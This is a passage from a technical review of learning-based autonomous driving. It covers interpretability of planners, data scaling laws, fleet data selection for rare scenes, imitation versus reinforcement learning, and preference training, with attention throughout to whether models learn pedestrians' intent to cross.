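Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used sparse autoencoders to study two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features without labels and represents each set of a network's activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the scenes that activate it most. Unlike a probe, this method can find things that nobody thought to look for.

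They also calculated how much each feature contributed to the planner's chosen path, and the most active features were often not the ones that contributed most. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at a left turn was highly active, but it counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. Other features responded to a car ahead, and they influenced the collision scores much more for paths that would have hit that car, as they should. But one of them also affected the score for obeying traffic lights, a case of causal confusion that probably arose because a car close in front often means a junction. GTRS learns to score paths for safety and progress as well as for similarity to human driving, so imitation is not necessarily the cause.

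*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a planner that learned from recorded human driving with one front camera. Groups of features indicated with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was going to turn left, turn right or go straight. The planner receives the route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. When the researchers combined 9,000 images with different routes and past motions, the route and past motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The remaining third depended on the image, partly through its interaction with the other inputs.

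In their most relevant experiment, Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to add pedestrians or stop signs to the pictures, or to turn green lights red, while keeping the car's past motion and route the same. They recorded which features responded, then increased each of those features directly and measured the effect on braking. If a feature rises when a pedestrian appears, increasing it should make the planner brake harder. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response and its effect on braking was only 0.17, so the strength of the response explained about 3% of the variation in the effect. The researchers note that flawed edits may have blurred the results, and that they did not let the planner drive.

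Adding a pedestrian tests whether the planner detects one, not whether it predicts what the pedestrian will do. But an editor that can insert a person at a crossing could also turn that person's head or move one foot off the kerb. Researchers could then measure whether the planner's features and braking respond to the change in posture alone, much as the proposed goose test would on a track.

Researchers could also run a frozen camera-based policy on the PIE clips and train one probe on its activations to predict who crossed and another to predict who the raters thought wanted to cross. They would need to train the same probes on a copy of the network saved before it learned to drive, in case it could already represent posture. If the second probe picked out people whom the policy drove past, information about intent would have reached the network, and the policy might have copied drivers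 who didn't yield. Researchers could then shift the activations towards "wants to cross" and let the policy drive in simulation to test whether that information affected its braking.

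## Half a million hours of driving: what more data improves

The small cloned policy that Jeon and colleagues probed stopped improving at about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or only about 50 hours of driving. A company with a fleet can record ten thousand times as much. Using that much data from Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that as the models and the data grew, the models predicted the recorded driving better and also drove better in simulation.

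### Eight road users at once

All of Waymo's recordings come from cars driven by people. The report gives the total as about 500,000 hours in its summary and 447,000 in its table. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second segments, then divided those into 541 million overlapping examples. In each example, the model receives five seconds of past movement and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users, which can include the Waymo car.

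The model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It builds each road user's path step by step, choosing each small movement from a fixed list as a language model chooses the next word. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the movement that actually followed. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the loss is 1.6 if the model had given that a 20% chance and 0.2 if it had given it an 80% chance.

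Like the prediction modules discussed earlier, the model learns from what pedestrians did as well as from what the driver did. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of watching others was as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, though, so it could take more miles of watching to match the demonstrations if the recordings came from elsewhere.

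The model's inputs are a map, the traffic lights, and each road user's position, heading, speed and size. They include no images or information about posture, so this model could not learn to read intent from a turned head, no matter how many hours of driving Waymo added.

### What a power law predicts

In a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found one in ONE-Drive, a dataset of 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. The distance between the planned path and the driver's path shrank in proportion to

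X^(−0.188)

where X is the number of demonstrations. Since 2^(−0.188) is about 0.88, doubling the data cuts the error by 12%. Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. A developer with 1,000 hours would have to add 39,000 hours to halve the error, and then about 1.6 million more to halve it again.

Waymo's researchers increased the size of the model along with the data. They trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on seven budgets of computing power. A model that is too small for its budget can't represent everything in the data, while one that is too large uses so much computing per example that it sees too few examples. For each budget C, the researchers found the best compromise:

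best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

Suppose a developer's best model has 10 million parameters and trains on 100 million examples. With ten times the computing power, the best model would have about 43 million parameters (10^0.63 ≈ 4.3) and train on about 275 million examples (10^0.44 ≈ 2.75). Baniodeh and colleagues say the model should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, by which they mean the ratio of the two exponents. That ratio is about 1.4 (0.63 / 0.44), and the published margins of error would allow a value from about 1.1 to 1.9. With these exponents, a developer who doubles the data should make the model about 2.7 times as large, which takes nearly five times the computing power.

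Enlarging the model helps little without enough data. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on Waymo's much smaller public dataset. They saw little improvement beyond about 5 million parameters and found signs that the model was memorising its training data. For the same amount of computing, Waymo's best models are about 50 times smaller than the best language models and train on far more data. Waymo's researchers suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

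The loss didn't follow a pure power law. It fitted better with a constant added:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Because b is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as computing power grows, and the loss approaches a floor, L∞. Some of this floor may come from people's real unpredictability, but Baniodeh and colleagues think the most likely causes are the limited dataset, the overlapping examples and the basic inputs. If a turned head would have revealed that a pedestrian was about to cross, the model's uncertainty about that pedestrian is part of the floor. Adding posture to the inputs could lower it in a way that more hours of driving could not.

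A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling laws as observed regularities that may break down beyond the tested range.

### Where the gains flatten

For the closed-loop test, Waymo's researchers gave each model a route and a little extra training, then let it drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others were controlled by imitation-trained models that could react. Ten times a second, the driving model generated 128 plans. The software picked one close to the rest, favoring plans that made progress, and carried out the first tenth of a second of that plan.

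A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if the distance it travelled differed greatly from the human driver's. The number of failures fell as computing power grew, again towards a floor. This is encouraging, because Dauner and colleagues had found that the planner with the best open-loop score drove badly. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that such comparisons involve planners of different designs, whereas they changed only the scale of a single design. They also say that the range of computing power they tested is too narrow to establish a power law for driving.

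However, the models and the data grew together, so the result doesn't show what more data would do alone. The failure count also combines collisions with differences in progress, so it could fall because the models matched human speeds better, even if they hit just as many pedestrians. These were also research models in a simulator, and Waymo's deployed cars use other software as well, including the validation layer described earlier.

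Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) varied the amount of data separately in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a model to plan the next three seconds from one front camera, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and tested it in places that were not in the training data. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of the planned path by 2.6%, from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres.

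They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. Their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would reduce the error at 8,192 hours by only about 7%. But a larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so much of the limit came from the size of the first network.

Their closed-loop results flattened much sooner:

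| Study | Amount of driving | Open-loop results | Closed-loop results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to 30,000 hours | Error falls 12% with each doubling | Safety gains slow between about 1,500 and 5,000 hours |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Error falls 2.6% with the last doubling | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | About 500,000 hours | Error keeps falling as model and data grow | Failures keep falling as model and data grow |

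NVIDIA's simulated cars left the road about once per kilometre on two highway routes with hardly any traffic, and neither a larger planner nor altered training images helped. Naumann and colleagues attribute these failures partly to distribution shift. The simulator's images may also have differed too much from the real images used to train the model. Waymo's models avoided that problem because they received lists of objects in both training and simulation. In the ONE-Drive study, progress along the route kept improving with more data, but compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly. Zheng and colleagues attribute the uneven improvement to causal confusion, among other limits of imitation.

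The type of output a model produces also affects how soon the gains flatten. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compares two kinds of planner in the CARLA simulator. Planners that produce a single best estimate gained less and less from extra data, while a diffusion planner, which can produce several paths, improved steadily up to the largest dataset. This fits the kerb example, where the best single estimate was to brake at 0.8 m/s², which no driver had done.

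Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveVLA-W0* that the training signal is too sparse when a large vision-language model learns only from the driver's actions. The model receives a few numbers for each scene, and they say no amount of extra driving makes up for this. They also trained their model to predict the next camera image, which shows what any pedestrian did. They report that this made additional data more valuable when training on 70 million frames.

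### What an average hides

All these curves plot averages, which rare scenes like the kerb example hardly affect. Suppose a model's average error is 1 metre, and its error is 5 metres in kerb scenes, which make up 1 in 10,000 scenes. The kerb scenes contribute half a millimetre to the average. Under the ONE-Drive power law, doubling the data would reduce the average by 12 centimetres, about 240 times that contribution. The average could therefore follow the power law even if the model learned nothing new about kerbs, or level off while the model was still getting better at them.

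In NVIDIA's study, the average error hid a benefit of side cameras. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. Adding a left and a right camera made almost no difference to the overall error, but in a closer analysis of one of the datasets, it reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%.

Waymo's researchers reported separate curves for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the loss for pedestrians also fell with scale. This is relevant to the second meaning of learning intent because the model explicitly predicts what pedestrians will do. But most pedestrians are walking along a pavement, where extending their current motion predicts their path well. A curve for people who stood at the kerb and then either crossed or stayed would be much more informative.

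### Adding rare scenes on purpose

Developers can choose to add data for the scenes a model handles badly. Zheng and colleagues sorted their demonstrations into 23 types of scene and picked lane changes and merges between main and side roads, two types that the model handled badly. They then raised the number of these scenes while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. For one type, going from 643 to 2,569 examples cut the average error from 0.79 to 0.59, about 25%. For the other, going from 4,972 to 21,836 examples cut it by 33%.

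According to the power law, quadrupling the whole dataset would cut the average error by 23%. It would also quadruple the number of merges, but it would take 6 million extra demonstrations, compared with about 1,900 for the first targeted set. The targeted set is much smaller because it leaves out everything except merges, and those merges aren't necessarily more instructive than ones collected by chance.

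Software could easily find these scenes from the map and the car's path. A pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb is much harder to search for. The results are also open-loop, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the model got worse at the scenes it saw less often.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automate the choice. They divide the available clips into groups and run small training experiments to estimate how much each group helps. For group i, they assume that adding n clips improves the driving score by

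aᵢ × (1 − e^(−n/τᵢ))

where aᵢ is the most that the group can contribute and τᵢ determines how quickly its benefit runs out. After τᵢ clips, the group has given 63% of what it can. The method takes one clip at a time from whichever group promises the largest next gain. It matched the score of a model trained on all the data with 42% fewer clips, and beat other selection methods with up to 80% less data.

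But the groups in the main experiments were four cities, and the score combines nine measures, such as collisions, lane keeping and comfort. If the test contains no hesitating pedestrians, clips of them can't raise the score, and the method has no basis for selecting them. So people have to find these rare scenes for the test before the software can find more of them for training.

### What a fleet sees in a day

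Elluswamy says that Tesla refines "500 years of driving" into a dataset small enough to store. If that is one day's driving by the whole fleet, it comes to about 4.4 million hours a day, nearly nine times Waymo's entire dataset. For rare scenes, the difference is enormous:

| How often the scene occurs | Expected in 500,000 hours | Expected in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 hours | 50 | 440 a day |
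| Once per million hours | 0.5 | 4.4 a day |
| Once per 100 million hours | 0.005 | 16 a year |
| Once per 10 billion hours | 0.00005 | One every six years |

With an average of 0.5 such scenes, a 500,000-hour dataset has a 61% chance of containing none (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61). The fleet would take about five months to encounter 643 of them, the number of merges that Zheng and colleagues started with.

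Tesla can't store all this driving, so it keeps only some of the scenes its cars meet. Elluswamy lists three ways of choosing them. The first uses explicit triggers, which are conditions that a programmer writes and might include hard braking. The second uses small neural networks to detect particular kinds of scene. The third compares what the driving model predicted with what happened, and keeps the clip if they differ.

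Even a good detector will mostly produce false alarms. If it fires by mistake once per 100 hours, the fleet will send 44,000 useless clips a day along with the four the engineers want. The engineers would need a second, more careful filter, which could run on Tesla's own computers because it would only examine the clips the first one selected.

Disagreement between model and driver is a more general signal because nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. In the kerb example, the policy that couldn't detect the cue differed from the driver by 3.2 m/s² in the 20 scenes with a crossing and by 0.8 m/s² in the others. A threshold of 2 m/s² would select exactly those 20 scenes.

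This selection removes the scenes that a model needs in order to learn the cue. Every selected clip shows a pedestrian at the kerb and a braking driver, so a policy trained on these clips alone would learn to brake for everyone at a kerb. It also needs clips of pedestrians who stayed where they were. A small network that detects anyone standing at a kerb would find both kinds of clip. Repeating the comparison between the policy and the drivers would also help, because a policy that brakes for everyone will act differently from drivers who carry on, and those clips will then be selected.

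Some hazards escape selection altogether:

| | Model would brake | Model would not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | No disagreement, though hard braking may trigger a recording | Disagreement, so the clip is kept |
| Driver does not brake | Disagreement, so the clip is kept | Nothing to trigger a recording |

Suppose a child between two parked cars is about to run out, then stops. The driver doesn't notice, the model doesn't react and the car passes safely. Unless a separate detector flags children between parked cars, nothing triggers the fleet to save the clip. Losing such clips does the most harm when a model is learning to read intent, because the most useful scenes are those with a visible cue that people usually miss.

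The fleet saves a clip when the model would have braked and the driver didn't. The model may have raised a false alarm, or it may have detected a danger that the driver missed. Training it to copy the driver in both cases will teach it to ignore some real dangers. Developers can often tell the two cases apart by what the pedestrian did next, but not by the driver's action alone.

### Does the tail outrun the data?

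Driving has a long tail of many kinds of situations that are each very rare. Elluswamy comes closest to saying that scale overcomes it. He says that anticipating the crash on the slippery highway is "only possible if you have a ton of data" that covers the unusual cases. But he also warns about simply adding more human driving, so he doesn't claim that scale alone is enough.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *OpenLongTail*, writing that progress is "fundamentally bottlenecked by the scarcity of edge cases" in curated datasets. They take dashcam videos of rare events, which show only the front view, and use a video generator to invent the side and rear views that a multi-camera model needs. In simulated rare scenes, an existing driving model collided 58.8% of the time. Extra training on 10,000 random recordings reduced this to 11.1%, and adding recordings of rare events,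 real or partly generated, reduced it to zero.

This is weaker support for their view than it seems. The percentages imply only about 18 test scenes, so the rare recordings prevented two more collisions after the random ones had prevented about eight. Generated views are also a doubtful source of cues to intent, because the generator has no data on which way a pedestrian outside the dashcam's view was looking.

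*SimScale* (2025) also starts from the diminishing returns of more real driving data, and uses simulated scenes to add variety. According to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), models that reason about a scene before acting do better on rare scenes than conventional models do, but none in its comparison handles them well.

Whether a fleet can encounter every kind of rare scene depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each one is. If 10,000 kinds each occurred once per 100 million hours, a dataset of 500,000 hours would contain about 50 rare scenes, nearly all of different kinds, and the next one would almost certainly be of a new kind. Tesla's fleet would encounter each kind about 16 times a year. If there were another 10,000 kinds, each a hundred times rarer, the fleet would encounter about four of these scenes every day, but after a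 year it would still have missed about 85% of the kinds. Some kinds of scene would therefore be missing even from a very large fleet's data, but a larger fleet makes unfamiliar scenes much rarer.

More data can help a model handle unfamiliar scenes. Zheng and colleagues left two types of scene out of training, one of which was steering around obstacles on a highway. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did worse on these than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap almost closed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on the familiar scenes. The researchers attribute this to the model combining two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

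Cues to intent may carry over in the same way. A person in a carnival costume may look unlike anyone in the recordings but will probably still look for traffic and lean forward before stepping out. A model that learned those cues from ordinary pedestrians could predict that this person is about to step out, unless it had learned to recognise pedestrians by their clothes. This is less likely to work between animal species, since their cues differ.

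Developers could measure how fast the tail is shrinking with the Good-Turing estimate. It divides the number of kinds of scene seen exactly once by the total number of scenes to estimate the chance that the next scene will be of a new kind. If a fleet has collected 1,000 rare scenes and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 30%. They could publish this figure each year, along with closed-loop results for kinds of scene left out of training. But the estimate covers only the scenes that the triggers caught, so it would leave out the child between the parked cars.

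## Imitation with and without reinforcement learning: Waymo's experiment

Developers can prepare a model for rare dangers by collecting more recordings, or by letting it get into danger in simulation and penalising it for bad outcomes. Waymo published experiments on the second approach in 2018 and 2022, and both times found that imitation alone failed in situations that human drivers had rarely or never got into.

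### Learning from crashes that never happened

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) trained a policy on about 60 days of continuous human driving, or roughly 26 million examples. A separate perception system turned the sensor data into a top-down drawing of the road, with the route, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The policy used this drawing to plan the next two seconds of driving. Pedestrians appeared only as moving boxes, so the policy had no information about where anyone was looking.

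A policy trained by plain imitation handled stop signs, red lights and lane following well enough. But in 20 simulated trials with a car parked at the side of the road, it hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. When the policy started off-centre before a bend, it never recovered.

Their remedy resembles Pomerleau's shifted images. They moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Because the input was a drawing, software could redraw it correctly for the new position, which isn't possible with a photograph of a pedestrian. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, and the researchers kept these on purpose. They also added a penalty for overlapping with other road users:

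L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

Here W and H are the width and height of the drawing, B(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car will cover the point (x, y), and Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. The penalty would be almost useless without the altered paths, because the recorded drivers never hit anything and a model that copies them closely has almost no overlap to learn from.

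The imitation loss rewards the model for copying the crashes in the altered paths, which conflicts with the penalty. Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation loss in a random half of the examples. This version hit the parked car in 10% of trials, while versions with the penalty but without the switching hit it about half the time. It also recovered from every off-centre start and later drove a real car. In an open-loop test, however, plain imitation came closer to the human drivers' paths.

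The researchers also removed stop signs or other vehicles from the drawing, and the policy changed its behaviour correctly in every scenario they tried. This is good evidence against causal confusion for those objects, but none of the scored tests involved a pedestrian at a kerb.

### Adding a reward to imitation

The ChauffeurNet researchers invented the mistakes in advance, whereas Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) let the policy make its own mistakes in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. During training, the policy drove in simulation through 10-second scenes taken from over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco.

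The researchers graded the scenes with a classifier trained on about 86,000 examples that people had labelled. It predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or a near miss if it drove the scene again. They then picked the 1%, 10% and 50% of scenes with the highest predicted risk. "Difficult" therefore means difficult for that planner, which is only a rough guide to how rare a scene is.

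Training maximises a sum of two terms:

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_D[log π(a | s)]

The first term, for reinforcement learning, adds up the reward R over the situations s and actions a that occur when the policy π itself drives, and the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The second term, for behaviour cloning, is large when π gives a high probability to what the drivers in the demonstrations D did. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

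The reward is very simple:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The "clip" function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle gets −0.6 at every step. A car more than a metre from both vehicles and road edges gets zero, however it drives. The definition includes only vehicles, although contact with other objects also counted as a failure in the tests.

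The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each policy hit something or left the road. MGAIL, the closed-loop imitator, trains in the simulator until its driving resembles the recordings, but gets no reward for safety. All four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
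|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Its lead over closed-loop imitation shrank from 1.6 percentage points on those scenes to 0.4 on the hardest half. On the full set of scenes it did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation, though with three training runs per method that difference could be chance. The full set also came from a different period, so its failure rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

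Imitation did well in common scenes because it had many examples of what to do there, including examples close to the situations its small mistakes were likely to lead to. The reward gives almost no guidance in such scenes. On an empty road, steering smoothly, swerving within the lane and driving too slowly all score zero. The policy trained on the reward alone swerved, and in one scene it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. When the methods trained on the full dataset, reinforcement learning alone had a lower failure rate than closed-loop imitation on the hardest 1% of scenes (5.3% against 7.3%) but a much higher one on all scenes (6.7% against 2.5%).

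Some of the combined method's safety may come from driving less far, since a car that covers 88% of the distance meets fewer hazards in ten seconds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained on the reward alone covered even less distance and failed more often. The simulator also counted some failures unfairly, because other road users repeated their recorded movements and didn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been.

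### A policy that never hits anyone and never yields

A collision penalty could help a policy learn to read intent in the first sense, which is reacting correctly when somebody is about to cross. In the kerb example, missing the cue barely changed the average imitation loss, but a penalty lets the developer decide how much a collision counts in training. The policy could also learn from cases where the human driver failed to notice a pedestrian.

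But the cue has to be in the simulation, and the reward has to give enough weight to later events. Lu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate of the recordings, a collision one second away counts 29% as much as an immediate one, and a collision three seconds away only 2% as much. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about three and a half seconds even at the 4 m/s² used in the kerb example, and about seven seconds at a gentler 2 m/s². This reward is therefore much better at teaching a car to avoid what is right in front of it than to anticipate what comes later.

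In one scene, the closed-loop imitation policy hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. This was safer, but a policy that keeps a metre away from every parked car would do the same without predicting that anybody would get out.

Replayed pedestrians move realistically but don't react to the car, which distorts what the policy learns about yielding. If a pedestrian in the recording waited for the car to pass, the replayed one keeps waiting even if the policy stops, so stopping achieves nothing. If the human driver stopped and the pedestrian crossed, the replayed one crosses regardless, and the policy must stop to avoid a collision. A pedestrian that reacted realistically would stay on the kerb if the car wasn't slowing. The policy would then get no penalty for driving on, so better simulation could make it less likely to yield.

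Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb, 1.5 metres from the car's path, and will cross only if the car slows. Driving past earns a collision reward of zero because the car stays more than a metre away, and stopping well short also earns zero. A policy trained only on this reward could drive past every such pedestrian without hitting one. If the developer adds a reward for progress, driving past becomes the best choice, even if the policy predicts perfectly what the pedestrian would do.

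The imitation term can preserve some courtesy. Suppose 30 of 100 drivers in the recordings stopped. If p is the probability that the policy stops and c is the progress reward it loses by stopping, training maximises

−c·p + λ(0.3 ln p + 0.7 ln(1 − p))

Without a progress reward, the best p is 0.3, the same as for the drivers. The best p falls to 0.16 if c equals λ, and to 0.05 if c is five times λ. A car that always takes the most likely action wouldn't stop in any of these cases.

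In a separate test, Lu and colleagues added a small progress reward and found that the car covered more distance without becoming much less safe. Their safety measure counted only collisions and leaving the road, so it could not have detected a loss of courtesy. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) combines the two methods differently. Its system learns a timid and an aggressive driving style by imitation, and uses reinforcement learning to switch between them. The reward counts only time and collisions, so it does not encourage switching to the timid style for somebody who is merely waiting.

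### Reinforcement learning without human driving to copy

Reinforcement learning alone gave weak results in 2022, but it can now do better. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy that starts from random settings and practises in simulations built from 922,703 recorded scenes. The reward includes reaching a goal and six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. The program multiplies the six scores, so a policy can't make up for a zero in one with a high score in another. A second, camera-based model then learns from the first policy's driving instead of from people's.

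On nuPlan, the first policy scored 95.2 out of 100 in one set of closed-loop tests with replayed traffic, compared with 93.5 for the human drivers' own recorded paths. The camera model equalled or beat the human driver on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths:

| | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
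| Camera model | 99.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Camera model with extra simulated scenes | 99.2 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The human driver did better on both safety measures, but the model made up for it by getting further along the route. A driver who slows to let someone cross is likely to lose points for progress on such a benchmark, so the model may have scored "better than a human" partly by driving less courteously.

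*DriveZero* also leaves the problem of replayed pedestrians unsolved. Simulated vehicles react to the car because they follow rules or, in the version Xiaomi uses for real-world deployment, because copies of the policy drive some of them. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. The training also still depends partly on human driving, because the goals come from where the recorded driver went next. If the driver had stopped for somebody, the goal could be just ahead of the car.

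Researchers disagree about how mature this approach is. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for driving as still at an early stage because it depends on carefully designed rewards and is often unstable in training.

Many teams therefore start with a model trained by imitation and then correct it. *CLEAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the path and speed that a pretrained model proposes. *OPTED* (2026) uses the idea behind DAgger, with a teacher program that labels the situations the policy gets into, and so avoids much of the computation needed to generate camera images for millions of practice steps.

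In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and came third in a closed-loop driving competition. Most of their improvement came from training on examples of the car correcting its own sideways drift. Training it further to imitate human recordings either had no measurable benefit or made it worse. How safely it brakes depends on openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead and on a rule-based speed layer, so a good competition result is weak evidence that imitation taught it to anticipate pedestrians.

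### Preferences instead of penalties

A collision penalty can't distinguish between two safe paths. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the important question is often which path is better, and preference-based training addresses it by training the model on pairs of paths with the better one labelled. Such a comparison could favour stopping for the waiting pedestrian even though neither path risks a collision.

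Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tried this on a Waymo model that had learned by imitation to predict eight road users. They point out that imitation can neglect things people value, including yielding to pedestrians. For each scene, the model proposes 12 paths, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the best after looking at camera images and a top-down view. This gives 11 pairs, each consisting of the chosen path w and a rejected path l. The loss for one pair is

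−log σ(β log(π_w / π_w,ref) − β log(π_l / π_l,ref))

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a path, and "ref" marks the model before this training. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the chosen path becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the earlier model.

The original model scored 7.29 out of 10 on a measure based on human ratings of paths. Training on preferences alone raised this to 7.44, further imitation of the best-rated paths raised it to 7.84, and the two together raised it to 8.16. Preference training therefore helped more when combined with further imitation than on its own. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also keeps a behaviour-cloning loss during preference training, to preserve the model's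 existing abilities.

Xu and colleagues did not let the model drive, so their scores don't show how other road users would respond. The method can choose only among paths the model already proposes. If the model stops for a waiting pedestrian 5% of the time and the 12 paths are independent samples, there is a 54% chance that none of them includes stopping. Gemini also sees only one image per second, so it could easily miss the quick glance in the other direction that Theisen and colleagues observed in people about to cross.

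### What developers say they train on

Waymo now trains its driving model on much more than examples of human driving. Waymo says that it used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving, but that it now has far more driverless mileage than manual mileage. It trains the model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties informed by a second model called the Critic. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the driving model to learn from. If a Waymo taxi responds well to a hesitating pedestrian, it could have learned to do so from any part of this process.

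Much depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. Waymo warns that replayed traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions" and says reinforcement learning needs traffic that reacts. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for simulated scenes. Waabi, which also develops self-driving vehicles, claims a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score reflects how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on real roads. It could be high even if simulated pedestrians gave unrealistic cues, provided the vehicle ignored pedestrians' cues both in simulation and on real roads.

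Wayve remains closer to learning from human driving. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company's recordings come from dashcams, vehicle fleets, manufacturers and robot operators. Software searches them for scenes that are unusual or that the model handles badly. Wayve also trains a model to generate driving scenes, which Kendall says recombines real data but doesn't replace it. He mentions reinforcement learning only for a small prototype from 2018, though Wayve may use it today.

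Kendall credits this training with "emergent" behaviour, such as edging forward at a turn until the car has a clear view. He also describes a road worker who stood on a pedestrian crossing but didn't want to step out, so the car had to judge whether it could pass without yielding. This is a good example of the intent at issue, but like Tesla's birds, it is a single case that the company chose, and a car that passes anyone standing still would have done the same.

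Waymo's shift towards its own driving data could make successive policies less courteous. In the worked example with c equal to λ, 30% of drivers stopped for the waiting pedestrian, and the policy trained on them stopped 16% of the time. A new policy trained on that one under the same reward would stop 9% of the time, and the next one 4%. A Critic that penalised failures to yield could prevent this. Waymo says its Critic checks safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Those checks should cover crossings where pedestrians have priority, but perhaps not places where a considerate driver would stop without having to.

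## Rare scenes with several acceptable answers: Waymo's long-tail dataset

When a flock of birds is standing in the road, one careful driver stops, another slows down and expects the birds to fly off, and a third steers around them. A recording contains only one of these responses, so a test that rewards closeness to the recording would count the other two as errors. Waymo has published a dataset of unusual scenes in which people rate several possible responses. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built it and includes a flock of birds among its opening examples.

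### Finding the rare scenes

The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the car. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but the segments add up to about 22 hours. Waymo released 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation, and it withholds the endings of the other 1,505 for testing. A model receives the images, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight, and it plans the next five seconds. Waymo's software was driving in some segments, so a model that copies all of them imitates that software as well as human drivers.

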